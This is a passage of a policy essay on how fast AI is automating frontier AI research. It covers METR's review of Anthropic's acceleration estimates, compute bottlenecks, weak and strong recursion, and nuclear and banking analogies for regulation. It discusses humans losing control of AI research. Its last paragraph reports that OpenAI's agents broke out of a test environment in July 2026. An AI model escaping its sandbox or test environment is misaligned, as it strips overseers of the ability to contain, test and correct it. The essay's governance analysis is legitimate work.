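Without METR, outsiders would have known even less. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading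 indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey.

Released models also gave little warning. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic's pace had not changed apart from a jump with Mythos. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, even in public models.

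Outsiders can evidently observe automated research from inside a company, but METR could do so only because Anthropic agreed, whereas IAEA inspectors have a legal right to enter declared nuclear plants. Like Anthropic, the IAEA keeps companies' secrets out of public reports, but it answers to a board of governments. Anthropic's redactions would matter less if a regulator could read the full report, and thezvi supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena it.

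### Compute or labour

AI research needs compute for experiments and training, and it needs labour from the people or AI agents who design them. If compute limits progress, a government can slow research by restricting chips. If automated labour can replace compute, for example by learning more from smaller experiments, a company could keep speeding up its research with the chips it already has.

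Suppose a company gets ten times as much research labour but no more compute. If every advance takes a fixed amount of compute, and the company already uses all it has, progress doesn't speed up. If labour and compute can replace each other freely and start out equally important, progress becomes 5.5 times as fast. A common formula between these extremes multiplies the square roots of the two inputs, which makes progress about 3.2 times as fast.

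Many researchers expected a speed-up near the low end. METR says a marked acceleration would be surprising because research has diminishing returns and progress has depended on growing compute. According to thezvi, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. If METR's result is right, it is evidence against the view that compute strictly limits progress. METR also saw no sign that a shortage of compute for experiments would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

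Kwa (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from Anthropic's claim that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the new code is as good as the old, all his economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

If a researcher spends half her time coding and half on other work that she can't speed up, even instant coding would let her do only twice as much of the other work, so she would need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code suggests that the other work is not such a strict limit, or that much of the additional code is worth little. A reply to Kwa describes the second possibility, in which easier coding lets a team test more product ideas without finding good ones more often.

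Staff reports could also be evidence of a bottleneck. Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast. Either something other than labour was slowing research, or the employees overestimated their gains. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence.

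Ball objects that METR ruled out only training compute. AI agents that write code, design experiments and analyse data use inference compute, the processing power that runs a trained model. Every leading company has expanded its inference compute enormously. Other sceptics note that Anthropic's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

Chips may remain a useful target for regulation even where automated labour replaces some experiments, because the AI agents doing that labour need chips too. But better algorithms let each chip do more research, so a fixed limit on compute would gradually lose its effect. Physics sets a minimum amount of uranium for a bomb, but nobody has found a comparable minimum amount of compute for AI research.

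### Few companies, quick copying

Only a handful of companies can automate frontier AI research, which should make an agreement easier to reach. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown in September 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, The Indian Express reports. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump did not. The companies have not yet made a binding agreement, and a deal among American companies would not cover Chinese developers.

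An AI company that slows down alone may lose customers to its competitors, so it benefits mainly if they slow down too. Countries that accepted nuclear limits got access to reactors and fuel. AI companies get no comparable reward for accepting limits, although a government could offer them public contracts or access to more compute.

McCandlish's reason for the redactions suggests that others could copy Anthropic's methods quickly if they knew them. Pakistan needed years to get its stolen centrifuge design working, but a competitor with enough chips and skilled staff might use a better training method within months. Secrecy slows copying but also makes it harder for outsiders to judge the danger.

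A regulator could deal with substitutes by limiting how fast models improve, whatever method the company uses. This would resemble the purpose-based ban on chemical weapons, which covers even unlisted chemicals. But the speed of improvement is hard to measure, and a company could dispute almost any finding if different analyses of the same scores give figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

### Weak and strong recursion

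Inspectors would also need to tell dangerous automation from ordinary software work. In *Iron Makes Iron*, published in November 2026, Ball distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology helps to make better versions of itself, from strong recursion, in which it develops its successor on its own. He says strong recursion has never happened in any field. People don't qualify either, because each generation passes on knowledge but doesn't design better brains for its children.

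Ball accepts METR's study as good evidence of weak recursion. The study measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that human researchers usually write the specifications, following goals set by managers. Anthropic staff likewise told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

He would support laws worldwide to keep people in control of AI development, but not a ban on weak recursion. He compares the present debate to the climate movement, and says parts of that movement moved from opposing carbon emissions to opposing energy use in general.

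Ball's distinction is hard to apply because a company could move from weak to strong recursion without anyone noticing. People hand over tasks to AI one at a time, and there may be no single experiment that marks the change. Experts already disagree about less demanding thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

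A few days before METR published its study, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress. After reading the study, METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company seemed to have already met it, thezvi reports. Such a threshold measures acceleration rather than autonomy, so crossing it would not prove that strong recursion had begun. If people with inside information can't agree on how much a company's progress has accelerated, they may also disagree about whether humans still control its research.

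Iran's 60% uranium needed little more enrichment to reach weapons grade, which shows why setting a limit close to the dangerous level can be risky. A ban on AI research automation that starts at full autonomy would similarly leave little time to respond if most of the work needed for strong recursion is already done at weak recursion, when people still do some of the research. But much of the work may remain at that point, because the last jobs left to people, such as deciding which questions are worth studying, could be the hardest to automate.

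Safety research makes dangerous uses even harder to identify. Companies use AI agents for interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, and for alignment research, which aims to make models follow people's intentions. Ball points out that research in both fields can also make models more capable. An inspector who watches an agent run an experiment may not know how the company will use the result. A rule could exempt safety research, but companies would then have a reason to describe more of their work as safety research.

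### How much warning would governments get?

Suppose a government needs six months to detect a dangerous acceleration, decide what to do and enforce its decision. If AI is improving at 1.9 times its old rate, it will make as much progress in those six months as it used to make in 11.4 (6 × 1.9). Using METR's confidence interval, the range is 9 to nearly 17 months. To limit progress to what used to take six months, the government would have to finish in a little over three.

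Six months may be optimistic. The US Commerce Department took about two years to blacklist the data-centre company Megaspeed. METR's study took 11 weeks, enough time for progress that would have taken nearly five months at the old rate. The calculation also assumes a constant pace, but METR sees a significant risk of further acceleration.

Higher test scores don't increase every danger at the same rate. Someone who wants to make a pathogen still needs materials and laboratory skill, and better AI can also help defenders. The calculation therefore estimates how much models may improve during a delay, not how much more harm they will do.

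Calculating an AI equivalent of breakout time would require an endpoint, the distance to it and the speed of progress. METR's study gives a rough speed, at which a dangerous capability that would have taken a year to reach at the old rate would now take about 6.3 months, or between 4.3 and 8 months using METR's interval. But nobody can measure the distance reliably, because AI has no equivalent of the IAEA's benchmark of 25 kg of uranium-235.

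Full automation of research is one possible endpoint. Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extended Anthropic's figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The projection relies on Claude's grading of its own contribution and assumes that the remaining tasks will be about as easy to automate as the earlier ones.

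A specific ability, such as carrying out a particular kind of cyberattack without help, would be easier to test for. Evaluators could then estimate how long a company would need to reach that ability if it devoted all its chips and agents to the task. Like breakout time, this estimate would measure capacity rather than intentions. Evaluators would need a separate estimate for each danger, as well as information about the company's unreleased models and total compute.

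### The case against nuclear models

A June 2025 guest article in AI Frontiers argues broadly against using nuclear controls as a model for AI. It says that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology and that no AI input is as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. It adds that AI becomes more valuable gradually, whereas even one old bomb transforms a country's position.

One paper compares nuclear suppliers to a cartel, which works only if its members control something nobody else can get. Free AI models nearly as good as the best would weaken a similar cartel for AI, because most users would have less need for restricted chips. The paper instead favours building on organisations such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for widely used products and services.

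This argument is strongest against attempts to control AI in general. Automated research at the frontier is narrower and needs a very large number of chips, and a model that is nearly as good is of limited use to a company trying to stay ahead. The paper also accepts that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make AI more like the atomic bomb, though it calls the idea unproven. It says governments don't regulate advanced degrees the way they regulate weapons. Britain, however, does vet many foreign postgraduates in sensitive subjects.

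*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, with the head of an AI company, who can decide to release a model. Most of the harm from a model comes later, when other people misuse it, but Gibbons still finds the comparison useful as a warning about giving so much power to one person. She quotes a *Foreign Affairs* article arguing that nuclear weapons have no equivalent to the public release of a powerful technology that people can use and improve.

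That difference matters less when a company automates research privately. An unreleased model in a data centre resembles a secret centrifuge plant more closely than a public model does, because few people control it and outsiders may not know what it can do.

Nuclear comparisons can also encourage a race. Gibbons notes that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI. In 2025, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

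Some nuclear lessons are useful even if AI is nothing like a bomb. Iraq's secret programme showed that inspectors can't rely only on declared sites, and an AI company could also have undeclared data centres. The 2015 Iran deal had to limit the country's uranium stockpile as well as its centrifuges. Similarly, a cap on research agents would do little if a company already had a model close to a dangerous capability.

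### Enrichment or leverage?

The way companies use AI in research today is more like bank leverage than uranium enrichment, because automation mostly amplifies dangers that exist without it. A limit on the pace of research could therefore help even if nobody can predict which danger will come first.

| | Uranium enrichment | Bank leverage | AI research automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens without it | No uranium bomb, though plutonium is another route | Smaller losses | Most of the same dangers, probably later |
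| Whether it speeds itself up | No | Partly: rising prices let banks borrow more | Yes, so far with human help |
| Unit of measurement | SWU and kilograms | Ratio of assets to capital | None that companies and regulators agree on |
| Who checks | International inspectors | Auditors and bank supervisors | Mostly the companies, sometimes invited evaluators |
| What absorbs a failure | Almost nothing after an explosion | Capital, then public rescues | Safeguards and public defences of unknown strength |

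The comparison with banks has limits too. Regulators can calculate roughly how large a loss a bank's capital will cover, but nobody can do the same for how much AI progress a given number of safety staff or cyber defenders can handle. Governments can rescue a failed bank, but they may not be able to reverse a pandemic or regain control of an AI system. Research could also move to companies or countries with weaker rules, just as lending has moved outside the banks.

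Enrichment is the closer comparison for strong recursion, in which AI develops its successors by itself. If people could lose control of AI only after that step, preventing it would prevent the harm. But the step may not be necessary, because less autonomous systems can also escape their limits. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment while people still directed the company's research.
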